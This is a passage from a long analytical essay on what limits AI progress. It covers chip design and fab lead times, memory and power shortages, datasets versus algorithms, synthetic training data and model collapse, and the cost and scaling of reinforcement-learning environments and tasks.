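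Taalas had already spent two and a half years developing the underlying design, which the two months do not include. It spent $30 million, at the bottom of Hooker's range, with a team of 24. HC1 uses an older 6-nanometer process, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), and needs neither HBM nor advanced packaging. If Bajic's figures are right, a small company can still afford to make an unusual chip.

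But a chip like HC1 would be of little use for discovering a new paradigm. Somebody has to train the model on other hardware first, and afterwards users can make only limited adjustments to it. Llama 3.1 was already about a year and a half old when Taalas announced the chip, and Bajic concedes that the model is not at the leading edge.

### Factories and shortages

A company that wants more of an existing chip doesn't need a new design, but it does need a factory with spare capacity. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, can add some capacity at its existing factories. Its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) describes converting machines from its 5-nanometer to its 3-nanometer process, moving work between processes and getting more wafers out of each factory. The wafers still take about four months to make.

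TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production, as quoted by SemiWiki. According to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, three factories that will use the 3-nanometer process should start volume production in the first half of 2027 in Taiwan, the second half of 2027 in Arizona, and 2028 in Japan.

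Factories have also become more expensive. Hooker cites an estimate that a factory cost $7 billion in 2017. In July 2026 TSMC announced a further $100 billion for Arizona, which Wei said would probably pay for four or more factories, some of them for packaging. That averages up to $25 billion per factory.

A new manufacturing process takes longer than a new factory. TSMC now needs five to seven years to develop a process, build the capacity for it and reach high-volume production. Its next major process, A14, should reach volume production in 2028. Transistors made of new materials take 10 to 20 years, according to a source that Hooker cites.

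These delays can overlap, since designers can work on a chip while its factory is being built. A 3-nanometer factory can make many different chips, so a new paradigm doesn't need its own factory unless it depends on an unusual process or material. Optical computing and some kinds of analog computing may well need one, and their supporters face a much longer wait than people who only need a new arrangement of ordinary transistors.

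Packaging is also in short supply. Demand for CoWoS, TSMC's method for joining accelerators to HBM, is growing by about 80% a year, and the company is trying to triple its capacity, according to t.media. At that rate demand triples in about 22 months, so even a successful expansion may barely ease the shortage.

Memory makers cannot keep up either. SK Hynix, a leading producer of HBM, said in October 2025 that it had already sold all the memory it would make in 2026. AMD (2026) calls memory "a critical constraint" for data centers, though AMD had a reason to stress the problem because it was announcing its purchase of a company that helps customers use memory more efficiently. But TSMC also said in July that rising component prices were hurting sales of consumer electronics.

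A shortage of electricity can delay the deployment of chips that are otherwise ready. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that he had chips he could not plug in because the company lacked finished buildings with power. Jouppi and colleagues write that because power for new data centers is hard to get, engineers now judge accelerators more by performance per watt than by performance per dollar. This makes an early, inefficient version of a new kind of chip harder to justify, since it would use power that could have gone to an established chip.

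These shortages matter less for testing an idea than for using it widely. A standard wafer holds about 60 chips of the largest size, so 100 wafers would yield about 3,000 working chips even if half were faulty. That would be plenty to test whether a method works, and TSMC could make them with a tiny share of its capacity. A researcher who wants an unconventional chip is more likely to lack the money to design it than the factory capacity to make it.

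### Why chip makers favor established methods

The cost of a design is nearly the same whether a company makes a hundred chips or a million. If the design costs F and each chip saves s compared with using a GPU, the company breaks even after

N = F / s

chips. Suppose that the design costs $500 million and that each new chip costs $10,000 and replaces a $30,000 GPU. The saving is $20,000 per chip, and the company needs 25,000 chips to recover its costs. If it can use 10,000 a year, that takes two and a half years after deployment. Add two and a half years for development, and the method has to remain useful for five years from the day the design work starts.

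A large company can make that bet on language models, which it already runs for millions of customers. Nobody can do the same calculation for an untested method, because N might be zero. Chip manufacturers are cautious for similar reasons. Early in 2026, Tom's Hardware quoted Wei as saying he was "very nervous" about whether demand for AI would last, since TSMC was planning to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year. By July TSMC had raised the figure to between $60 billion and $64 billion, but the money was to meet orders from customers whose plans it knew well.

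A chip design can remain useful after the methods it was built for decline. Google kept the same basic design through five generations of training chips, starting with TPU v2 in 2017, although skeptics warned at the time that changes in the field would make that chip obsolete. Transformers grew from 21% of Google's neural-network workload 15 months after their publication to 74% in 2026. Recurrent networks, which made up 29% of the work on the first TPU in 2016, fell to less than 0.5%.

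Jouppi and colleagues take this as evidence that a specialized design can adapt to new methods. It may also be evidence for the hardware lottery. Transformers suit TPUs better than recurrent networks do, so the design may have lasted because researchers chose methods partly for their fit with the hardware. Google's figures fit both explanations.

Google gives about 5% of each TPU's area to SparseCores, small processors for looking up scattered entries in large tables, a task that matrix units do badly. It built them for recommendation systems and later found that they could also handle some of the communication between chips when training transformers. A chip maker could partly hedge against a change in methods by setting aside a similarly small area for less proven operations, but this would not make an unusual method competitive if the method needed the rest of the chip too.

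### Testing an idea without its chip

Researchers can learn a good deal about a chip before anyone makes it. The simplest way is to test a method's accuracy separately from its speed. Accuracy usually doesn't depend on the chip, so they can train a small version of the method slowly on GPUs, imitating unusual arithmetic in software if necessary. They can then estimate the speed from the planned chip's memory and arithmetic units, much as the roofline model does.

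Testing on a simulated chip works less well for methods that need a long training run before they show any advantage. A detailed software simulation of a large chip may run only about 1,000 clock cycles per second, compared with a billion on the real chip, so simulating one second of the chip's work takes more than 11 days. Machines called emulators can run about a million cycles per second, which cuts this to 17 minutes. That is fast enough to check the circuits and run short programs, but a week of training on the real chip would take 19 years on an emulator.

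A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture, so they can load a new circuit in hours instead of waiting months for a new chip. But Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose found in 2007 that basic logic on an FPGA took up about 35 times as much area as on a custom chip and ran three to four times slower. Modern FPGAs narrow the gap with ready-made arithmetic units, but Hooker reports that programming even simple algorithms on them remains slow and painful. Google considered FPGAs for its first TPU and decided against them, according to DatacenterDynamics.

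Cloud companies rent out FPGAs and several kinds of accelerator, so a researcher can try a method on an uncommon chip without buying one. Groups with their own chip designs can share a set of masks and receive a few small test chips for much less than the price of a full production run. Babbage had neither option. An idea that needs new hardware can now attract some support before that hardware is finished, provided its merits are visible at a small scale.

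### Whether AI shortens the path

Hooker hoped AI would make chips cheaper to design, and mentioned early experiments in which a program learned to place a chip's parts. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published the main results in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021). Their program learned by trial and error where to put a chip's large memory blocks. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those engineers took months to make.

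Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues disputed the results in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They rebuilt the method and found that simulated annealing, a much older search technique, generally did at least as well. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics had skipped a central part of the method, training the program on earlier chips first, and had given it far too little compute. They also pointed out that Google had used the program's layouts in several generations of TPUs.

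Google's continued use of the program is good evidence that it works, but not that it beats the best alternative. Outsiders cannot check whether it does, because the TPU designs used in the original tests are secret. The dispute has limited bearing on lead times, because placement is only one part of layout, which takes two to six months in the table above. Even instant, perfect placement would leave most of the schedule unchanged.

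More recent systems work on other stages. Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose and test programs, had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and that Google would include the simplified version in a future TPU. OpenAI says its models sped up parts of Jalapeño's design but has not said by how much. It also credits Broadcom's experience and close cooperation between the hardware and software teams. AMD has agreed to use Anthropic's Claude to develop software for its chips faster, according to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026).

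AI could in principle speed up architecture, logic design, verification, layout and software, since engineers do all of these on computers. It can do much less about masks, wafers, packaging and installation, which are physical processes. If D is the time that AI can shorten, s is how many times faster it makes that work, and P is the time for everything else, the total is

T = D / s + P

In the short case, design and software work takes 11 months and the remaining steps take 6. Making the design and software work ten times faster would cut the total from 17 months to about 7. In the long case, design and software work takes 29 months and the remaining steps take 19, including six months to remake a faulty chip. The same speedup would cut that total from 48 months to about 22. After that, better verification might save more time than even faster design, because a chip that works the first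 time avoids the six-month remake.

Cheaper design would also lower the number of chips a company has to sell to break even. If AI cut the $500 million design cost in the earlier example to $50 million, that number would fall from 25,000 to 2,500, and more companies could afford to bet on an unusual method. Masks alone can cost tens of millions of dollars on the newest processes, so design costs could not fall much further unless a company moved to an older process, as Taalas did.

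## How datasets decide which ideas succeed

People can make a dataset without a factory. Fei-Fei Li's team labeled ImageNet in two years, which is less time than many new chips take to reach a data center. If progress on new ideas is limited mostly by data, people could speed up machine learning fairly cheaply by collecting the right examples.

### Six breakthroughs and their ages

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, made this case in 2016 in *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short essay for the website Edge. He took six famous advances and asked how many years the main algorithm and the main dataset had been available. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

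| Advance | Algorithm | Age | Dataset | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994: human-level speech recognition | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts | 3 |
| 1997: Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| 2005: Google translates Arabic and Chinese | Statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
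| 2011: Watson wins *Jeopardy!* | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents, many from Wikipedia | 1 |
| 2014: GoogLeNet nears human accuracy on photographs | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| 2015: DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment | 2 |
| Mean | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

In all six rows the dataset was the last to arrive, so Wissner-Gross suggested that datasets "might have been limiting factors."

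But the ages depend on where he starts counting. He describes five of the six systems as using a variant of an older algorithm, and he counts from the original algorithm but from the latest version of each dataset. Watson's documents are one year old in the table because IBM had updated them the year before, although Wikipedia had been online since 2001. Google gathered its text in the year of the breakthrough, so that dataset's age is zero.

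GoogLeNet's row changes if the count starts from the newest algorithm the network needed. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who built it, wrote that dropout remained essential, and Hinton's group first described dropout in 2012. On this count, the algorithm was two years old instead of 25, and ImageNet, released in 2009, was five years old, so the dataset came before the method. GoogLeNet also reduced the top-5 error to 6.7%, compared with 16.4% for five AlexNets trained on the same photographs, so new data cannot explain the improvement.

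Correcting this row lowers the algorithms' mean age from 18 years to 14. DeepMind published its deep-network version of Q-learning in 2013, the same year as the Atari environment. Correcting that row too lowers the mean to 11. The datasets are still younger on average, but the gap is much smaller than Wissner-Gross's.

Two other rows are doubtful. Deep Blue used its collection of grandmaster games mainly to guide its opening moves. It won largely because IBM had built 480 special chess chips, which together examined about 200 million positions per second, so hardware is more likely than data to have been the limiting input. As for speech, no program in 1994 recognized spontaneous speech as well as people do. Well over a decade later, the same family of methods still got 27.4% of the words wrong in Microsoft's test on telephone calls.

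Wissner-Gross also chose his cases from the most publicized successes, which leaves out datasets that changed nothing. Researchers often commission a dataset because a method looks ready for it, so a new dataset may be a sign that the method was already working.

He predicted that the algorithms and hardware of 2016 might already be enough to write long creative works or pass standardized exams, given the right training data. GPT-4 passed many such exams in 2023. However, it was a transformer, a design from 2017, and its training used more than a thousand times the compute of any run in 2016.

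### Jack Morris's four datasets

The AI researcher Jack Morris makes a bolder version of the argument in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* (2025). He counts four breakthroughs and pairs each with a source of data that researchers had never used on a large scale:

- Deep networks learned from ImageNet.
- Transformers learned from text on the web.
- Chatbots learned from people's ratings of their answers.
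- Reasoning models learned from verifiers, programs such as calculators and compilers that can check an answer.

Morris thinks the underlying methods existed by the 1990s. He traces the loss function for language models to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. Chatbots and reasoning models also use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and learns from a score, and he traces their version of it to 1992.

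ImageNet is the best example for the argument that datasets decide which ideas succeed. DanNet already used most of AlexNet's method, but without ImageNet results it persuaded few researchers. However, entrants in the ImageNet competition had the dataset for two years before AlexNet and made little progress with it.

Web text fits Morris's argument less well, since Google had 2 trillion words by 2007 and still translated with a lookup table for years. Morris replies that if nobody had invented transformers, researchers might have used LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, or state-space models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an experiment in which an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach the same performance in small training runs, and 26 times as much in runs 30 times larger. Learning from the web would therefore have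 taken far more compute with LSTMs than with transformers.

State-space models are a better substitute. Morris describes researchers who spent about a year adjusting one until it roughly matched a transformer trained on the same data. He takes this as a hint that each dataset limits what any model can learn from it, but a third design might still do better than both. The state-space model was also a new idea, so the example shows only that more than one new idea would have worked.

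Human ratings were available long before anyone used them this way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments. This was five years before OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Morris says was, to his knowledge, the first use of the method. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 people to write and rank answers. Any large company could have hired 40 people in 2012, but no program at the time wrote answers worth ranking.

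Compilers have existed since the 1950s. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, gives a better explanation of why reasoning models came so late: language models first had to become good enough to get some answers right by themselves. If a model makes 64 attempts at a problem and each has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴

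This is 96% when p is 5%, so the model has a success to learn from on nearly every problem. It falls to 0.006% when p is one in a million, so the verifier almost never has anything to reward.

Morris writes that AlexNet and transformers "unlocked" their data. If so, the data already existed and the methods came later, which is nearly the opposite of what his title claims.

### Is algorithmic progress really data progress?

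Forecasters usually divide progress in language models into more compute and "algorithmic progress," which covers everything that compute can't explain. Millidge argues that much of this algorithmic progress is really better data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but gets far better results. He attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's training data, which are more plentiful and much closer to what benchmarks test. He suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008.

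Millidge offered no measurements, but he proposed testing old and new methods on both old and new data. In 2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, on Dwarkesh Patel's website, reported an experiment of this kind. The experimenters took one published model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models using combinations of them. They scored the models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests and calculated the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed for the same score. The gain over six years was 12.0 from better data and 3.7 from better model recipes.

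If these gains simply multiplied, using both would cut the compute by a factor of 44. The measured improvement from using both was 1.57 per year, which over six years gives

1.57⁶ ≈ 15

So the gains overlap a good deal, and the separate figures exaggerate what data and recipes achieve together.

The largest runs in the experiment used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 20 times AlexNet's compute but tens of millions of times less than the largest runs of 2025. The experimenters point out that small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so careful filtering may help them more than it helps large ones. Many improvements to model recipes also exist to keep very large runs stable, a benefit that small runs cannot reveal. The results also depend on the choice of test. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the simpler collection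 from 2019, probably because the tests favored ordinary English prose.

Other estimates give data a smaller share. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, examines a model called nanochat, which matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 at about 1/600 of the training cost. The post guesses that this might break down as

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning methods) × 2.5 (faster code) × 8 (better data) = 600

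A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, says that the Muon optimizer alone is worth about a factor of two. It also compares three families of models and finds a gain of more than tenfold on one common-sense test, without synthetic data or training on another model's outputs. The comparison is inconclusive because at least two of those families were trained on different collections of human text.

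Even if data did produce most of the gain, that would not show that researchers had been waiting for data. Most of the collections in the 2026 experiment are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The 2025 collection improved on earlier ones partly because its makers trained a program to predict which pages would help a model. The pages already existed, and the makers added an idea for how to choose among them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom the experimenters cite, thinks automated researchers could make this kind of progress by testing one selection after another.

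Data written by experts count fully as an input, because even clever filtering can't find expert reasoning that nobody has written down. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI each have annual revenue of around $1 billion, and believes most of it comes from AI companies that want labeled examples.

### How a shared test settles an argument

Until the mid-1980s, the US defense research agency DARPA funded AI researchers generously but had no good way to judge their work. According to one history quoted by Koch and Peterson, DARPA's managers relied partly on the speakers' "body language, perspiration, and nervousness." *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), which draws on interviews with language researchers, describes a similar period in which people gave small demonstrations and hoped to amaze the audience.

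In 1985, a DARPA manager named Allen Sears proposed a contest. Each team would write a program for the same task, DARPA would test the programs on data the teams had not seen, and the most accurate would win the grant. Every team would have to share its methods. The first contest, in 1987, compared two speech-recognition programs. Carnegie Mellon's program used hand-written rules, while the company BBN's used a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely different sequences of sounds are. BBN's program won narrowly that year and easily the next.

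Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, but linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering." Koch and Peterson say this was mainly because computers had been too slow and digital recordings too scarce to train them well. Faster computers and more recordings had since become available, and the contest made the improvement visible to people who disliked the method. DARPA's managers could read the scores without taking a side on how language works.

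A test can only reward improvements that are larger than its random error. If two programs each get a share p of n test examples wrong, chance alone typically produces a difference between them of about

√(2p(1 − p) / n)

If two models with error rates of about 20% are tested on separate sets of 500 examples, the standard error of the difference between their measured error rates is 2.5 percentage points, so the test could not reliably detect an idea that lowers the error rate by one point. With 100,000 examples in each set, the standard error is 0.18 points, and the same improvement would be clear.

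Small datasets, however, let researchers test ideas faster. *How Small is Big Enough?* (Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez, 2024) traces the influence of CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny color photographs in ten categories. Hinton had students at a 2008 summer school label them. One pass through CIFAR-10's training images involves about 1,200 times fewer pixel values than one pass through AlexNet's, so researchers could try many designs in the time one ImageNet run would take. Yoshua Bengio told Souza and colleagues that experiments on CIFAR-10 turned up tricks for training deeper networks, which Krizhevsky then applied to ImageNet. Rob Fergus, who helped create the dataset, doubts that AlexNet would have happened without it.

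These are recollections from people close to the project. Souza and colleagues also surveyed 295 researchers, of whom 76% called CIFAR-10 very or extremely important to deep learning, but the survey included only people who had mentioned the CIFAR datasets in their own papers. The interviews are more convincing because they explain how the dataset helped, which was by letting researchers run experiments with little compute.

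### What a single score leaves out

Suppose that method A has a 20% error rate after training on 1,000 examples and 15% after a million, while method B's error rate falls from 40% to 5%. A wins with 1,000 examples and B wins with a million, so the choice of dataset size largely determines which method succeeds.

Researchers used to publish learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of examples and would show the strengths of both methods. According to Koch and Peterson, tables of final accuracy have largely replaced these curves, which removed some of the incentive to invent methods that learn from little data. They find that, in 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018, work on neural networks grew sharply in 2013 while work on other methods stayed flat. They think benchmarks contributed to this, because the safest way to get a record score is to make a small change to the method that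 holds the current record. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later paper on the same history, adds that deep networks are hard to understand, which makes it difficult to judge them by anything but their scores.

Flat output is weak evidence that benchmarks held back good ideas, since researchers may have abandoned methods because they worked less well. Koch and Peterson acknowledge that millions of people still use the older methods where deep networks are impractical. A new method can still win acceptance, as neural networks did in 2012, if it performs well with the kind and amount of data that the field's main benchmarks provide. If a method needs a different benchmark, its proponents first have to persuade others to adopt that benchmark.

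### When models write the training data

AI companies now train language models partly on synthetic data, meaning text that other models wrote. If a model could produce good training text in any quantity, data would no longer be a separate input, because companies could use compute to generate it.

Recent experiments show that compute can make a small collection of real text much more useful for training. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) uses only 200 million tokens of real web text to train a 300-million-parameter model. Repeating the text with carefully tuned settings gives a loss of 3.55 at best. Adding machine-written variations of the text lowers the loss on real text further, and it keeps falling as the number of variations grows. Joining the variations into long documents allows more of them to be added before the benefit levels off.

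*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model on another model's rewrites of 5 billion tokens. The trained model outperforms the one that did the rewriting, so it must have done more than copy a stronger model.

Stretching data this way takes extra compute. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), synthetic text gave better results than repeating the original, but the whole process took 5.0 times as much compute for a 400-million-parameter model and 2.6 times as much for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Generating the text took only 27% and 19% of those totals, and training took the rest.

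The case for synthetic data is weaker where real text is plentiful. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tests a method that trains a model on artificial data before training it on language. Earlier studies had reported that this lowered perplexity by up to 8.6%. In the new experiments, the method can help when there is little real text, but using the same compute to train on real text works as well or better in every comparison. This finding does not contradict the results on rewritten documents, which are different from artificial warm-up data.

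A further worry is that models trained on one another's output lose variety. The statistics are easiest to see with a bell curve. Fit one to n measurements, draw n new values from the fitted curve, fit another curve to those, and continue. Each round multiplies the expected variance by

1 − 1/n

With 100 values per round, only about 37% of the original variance is left after 100 rounds. Rare values are among the first to disappear. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the equivalent problem in language models, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns that it can erase linguistic diversity.

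Companies can add synthetic text to their real text rather than replace it. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) studies a single round of training on synthetic text. Rephrased documents mixed with natural ones caused no visible deterioration, but newly generated textbook-style material produced some of the patterns predicted by the theory of model collapse, possibly because the rephrased documents stayed closer to text a person had written.

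*It's All Training* (2026) proposes a fully synthetic recipe for training language models. But the model that generates the text has to learn language first, and until now models have learned it from text that people wrote. Savings in compute can also depend on earlier training. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of that model's training compute, but someone first had to collect data for the larger model and train it.

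Rewriting also cannot add a fact that is in neither the original text nor the model doing the rewriting. A model can describe a new drug in a thousand ways, but someone has to run a trial to find out whether it works. New facts are easier to get in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the results. If a model writes 1,000 proofs and a proof checker accepts three, those three may contain steps that no one had written down before, and producing them takes only compute.

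## Simulators and task environments for learning agents

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error, and it needs an environment that responds to whatever the learner does. For example, a model can learn to write proofs by submitting each one to a proof checker, which reports whether it is valid.

### Why practice has to be cheap

The learner, or agent, observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the outcome. This loop repeats, and training makes actions that led to high rewards more likely.

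Q-learning, the method behind DeepMind's Atari player, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. It corrects the estimate a little after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, α is the step size, and γ, which is slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The maximum is over the actions a′ that the agent could take next. Suppose the agent estimates a move's value at 2, receives a reward of 1, and estimates the value of its best next move at 3. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the first estimate rises to 2.17. A reward at the end of a long game affects the opening moves only through many small corrections like this, so agents need a lot of practice.

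The environment therefore has to run fast, return to its starting state after a failure, and score outcomes without a person watching. Live websites do all three badly. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that most sites have no reliable way to reset, that agents cannot undo some actions (such as deleting an item), and that changing pages can produce false rewards. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) also cites the cost of calls to outside services as a reason to practice on synthetic data.

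The time that practice takes is

days = steps / (steps per second per copy × copies × 86,400)

DeepMind's agent took about 50 million steps per game. It chose an action every four frames, and an Atari console shows 60 frames per second, so at normal speed it would have had to play each game for 39 days.

| Setting | Steps per second per copy | Copies | Time for 50 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
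| Atari game at normal speed | 15 | 1 | 39 days |
| Atari game at 100 times normal speed | 1,500 | 1 | 9 hours |
| Online game on OpenAI's Universe platform | 5 | 32 | 3.6 days |
| Simulated robots on one GPU | 50 | 4,096 | 4 minutes |

The speeds for the faster Atari game and the robots are plausible assumptions, and the times leave out the work of training the network.

### From Atari games to Universe

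For some tasks, the rules are all the environment an agent needs. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, for example, learned backgammon in the early 1990s by playing against itself. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) provided a single interface to hundreds of Atari 2600 video games. The games run on an emulator, a program that imitates the console, and the score can be read directly from the emulated console's memory. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues list DeepMind's agent among the environment's high-profile successes. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), most reinforcement-learning papers used the environment once it became available.

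Wissner-Gross treated this environment as the dataset whose absence had held back Q-learning. But the emulator dates from 1996 and the games are older, so someone could have built much the same environment years earlier. A researcher who had done so in 2002 would still have lacked the computing power to train DeepMind's network.

Physics simulators did the same job for movement. MuJoCo, released in 2012, calculates how jointed bodies move and make contact, and *RL from Physical Feedback* (2025) describes it as known for speed and accuracy. Researchers had to buy a license until DeepMind acquired MuJoCo in 2021 and made it free. In April 2016 OpenAI released Gym, which gave many environments the same basic commands so researchers could try one algorithm on all of them.

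Universe followed in December, connecting agents to ordinary software through a remote desktop, where they saw the screen and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse. In *Issue 19* of his newsletter, Jack Clark (2016) saw OpenAI's investment in the project as a sign that competition in AI was now over environments and computation rather than static datasets.

The first release of OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) included 1,000 Flash games, but only 100 had rewards. Each game stored its score differently, so OpenAI trained a network to read scores off the screen. Agents had to play in real time and cope with delays. Even so, one agent learned Pong in an hour, scoring +17 on a scale from −21 to 21. The game ran so fast that people averaged about −11. OpenAI wrote that solving Universe as a whole was far beyond current techniques, and hoped that progress would come as quickly as it had on ImageNet.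 Progress was slower, and OpenAI later replaced Universe with Retro, which went back to emulated console games.

Simulators meanwhile became much faster. Usually, CPUs calculated the physics and passed the results to a GPU that trained the network. *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak et al., 2021) put both jobs on the GPU and reported training 100 to 1,000 times faster. The developers work for Nvidia, which sells the GPUs, but the source of the gain is clear enough. A GPU can do the same arithmetic for thousands of simulated robots at once, and the data never has to leave the chip.

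However fast a simulator runs, people still have to set up the task. A position paper from MIT's Improbable AI Lab, as summarized by the research institute IAIFI, argues that the human labor of preparing a training environment is the real bottleneck in robot learning. Transferring the learned skills to physical robots is a separate problem.

### Yao's argument about prior knowledge

In *The Second Half* (2025), the AI researcher Shunyu Yao argues that agents lacked prior knowledge, meaning what an agent knows before it starts. He divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and these priors. Researchers concentrated on algorithms for decades. OpenAI then built environments, and its agents learned to play the video game Dota and control a robotic hand, but they never came close to using the web, and skills from one domain did not transfer to another. Yao says the missing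 priors eventually came from training language models on text.

People depend on priors too. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) changed a game's appearance so that players could no longer use what they knew about things like ladders and keys. The time players needed to finish the game rose from about 2 minutes to over 20.

Millidge's point about reasoning models, that they need some early successes to learn from, applies even more strongly on the web. Suppose that a task takes ten correct actions in a row and that each page offers 50 possible actions. An agent that clicks at random succeeds with probability

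(1/50)¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁷

TextWorldExpress, a 2022 text-game simulator listed in Gwern's *'RL scaling' directory*, runs a million steps per second. Even so, on a task that requires ten correct choices in a row, a random agent would need about 31,000 years on average to earn its first reward. An agent that understands pages well enough to choose correctly 70% of the time succeeds in 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of its attempts, and training can improve on that. Jason Wei describes this order in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, where imitation first raises the success rate above zero and reinforcement learning then increases it.

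Universe is weaker evidence for Yao than he suggests, because it was slow and mostly unscored, and those faults alone might have made it fail. Its browser tasks are stronger evidence. On some of them, OpenAI found that agents had great difficulty finding any reward by exploring, but could solve the tasks after copying human demonstrations. The environment was the same in both cases, so the agents struggled at first because they lacked knowledge.

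Priors were not enough by themselves, though. In 2019 Yao trained an agent based on GPT-2 to play text games. It needed millions of steps to improve at a single game and could not transfer what it learned to new ones. He credits agents' later success partly to letting them reason in words before they act, an idea that needed no new environment. The priors came from web text and a great deal of compute, so he is in effect moving much of the credit from environments to data and compute.

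Environments also became scarce again once agents had priors from language pretraining. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train and develop ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The purchase suggests that pretraining had not given web agents everything they needed.

### What companies build and buy

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and the startups that supply them. In this industry, an environment is a set of possible actions and the software they affect, and each task adds an instruction and a grader. A coding environment might contain a project with a bug, and the grader runs tests to check whether the model fixed it. A copy of Excel might come with hundreds of tasks, such as making a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference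 solution. Mathematics problems often need no environment beyond an answer to check.

A common training method has the model attempt each task several times and gives each attempt an advantage of

(reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

If 2 of 8 attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, the successes get +1.73 and the failures get −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from them. Builders therefore aim for tasks that the current model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, and they have to replace those tasks as the model improves.

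The interviewees put the price of most tasks at $200 to $2,000. SemiAnalysis reports about $20,000 for a copy of a website, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the computing cost of using a task. If each attempt takes 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, 64 attempts cost

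0.5 × $15 × 64 = $480

and five training runs cost $2,400. Mechanize builds environments and so has a reason to call cheap ones wasteful, but the arithmetic is sound if its assumptions hold.

Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks. That is still far less than the $19 billion that Barber and Denain give as OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2026, so money is probably not the main obstacle. Several interviewees said that the hard part was managing many more task builders without letting quality fall.

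### Whether more environments help

People use "environment scaling" to mean several things. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) separates collecting more attempts in one environment, adding tasks under the same rules, and building worlds with different rules. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, provide the clearest evidence that variety matters. They wrote 400 small environments by hand, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku. Each can generate unlimited problems and makes them harder as the model improves. They trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, and accuracy on 50 other environments rose with each increase. Since even one environment could generate unlimited problems, the larger collections must have helped by adding new kinds of problem.

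Training on all 400 environments raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing its original training used more than three times as much compute and raised the score by only 0.49 points. But the model had already learned most of what it could from its original data, so almost any good new material might have helped more than further training on that data.

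*EnvFactory* (2026) reports that scores on tool-use tasks rose when the number of environments grew from 50 to 75, and rose again, but by less, when it grew to 85. The second gain should have been smaller anyway, because that increase added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first.

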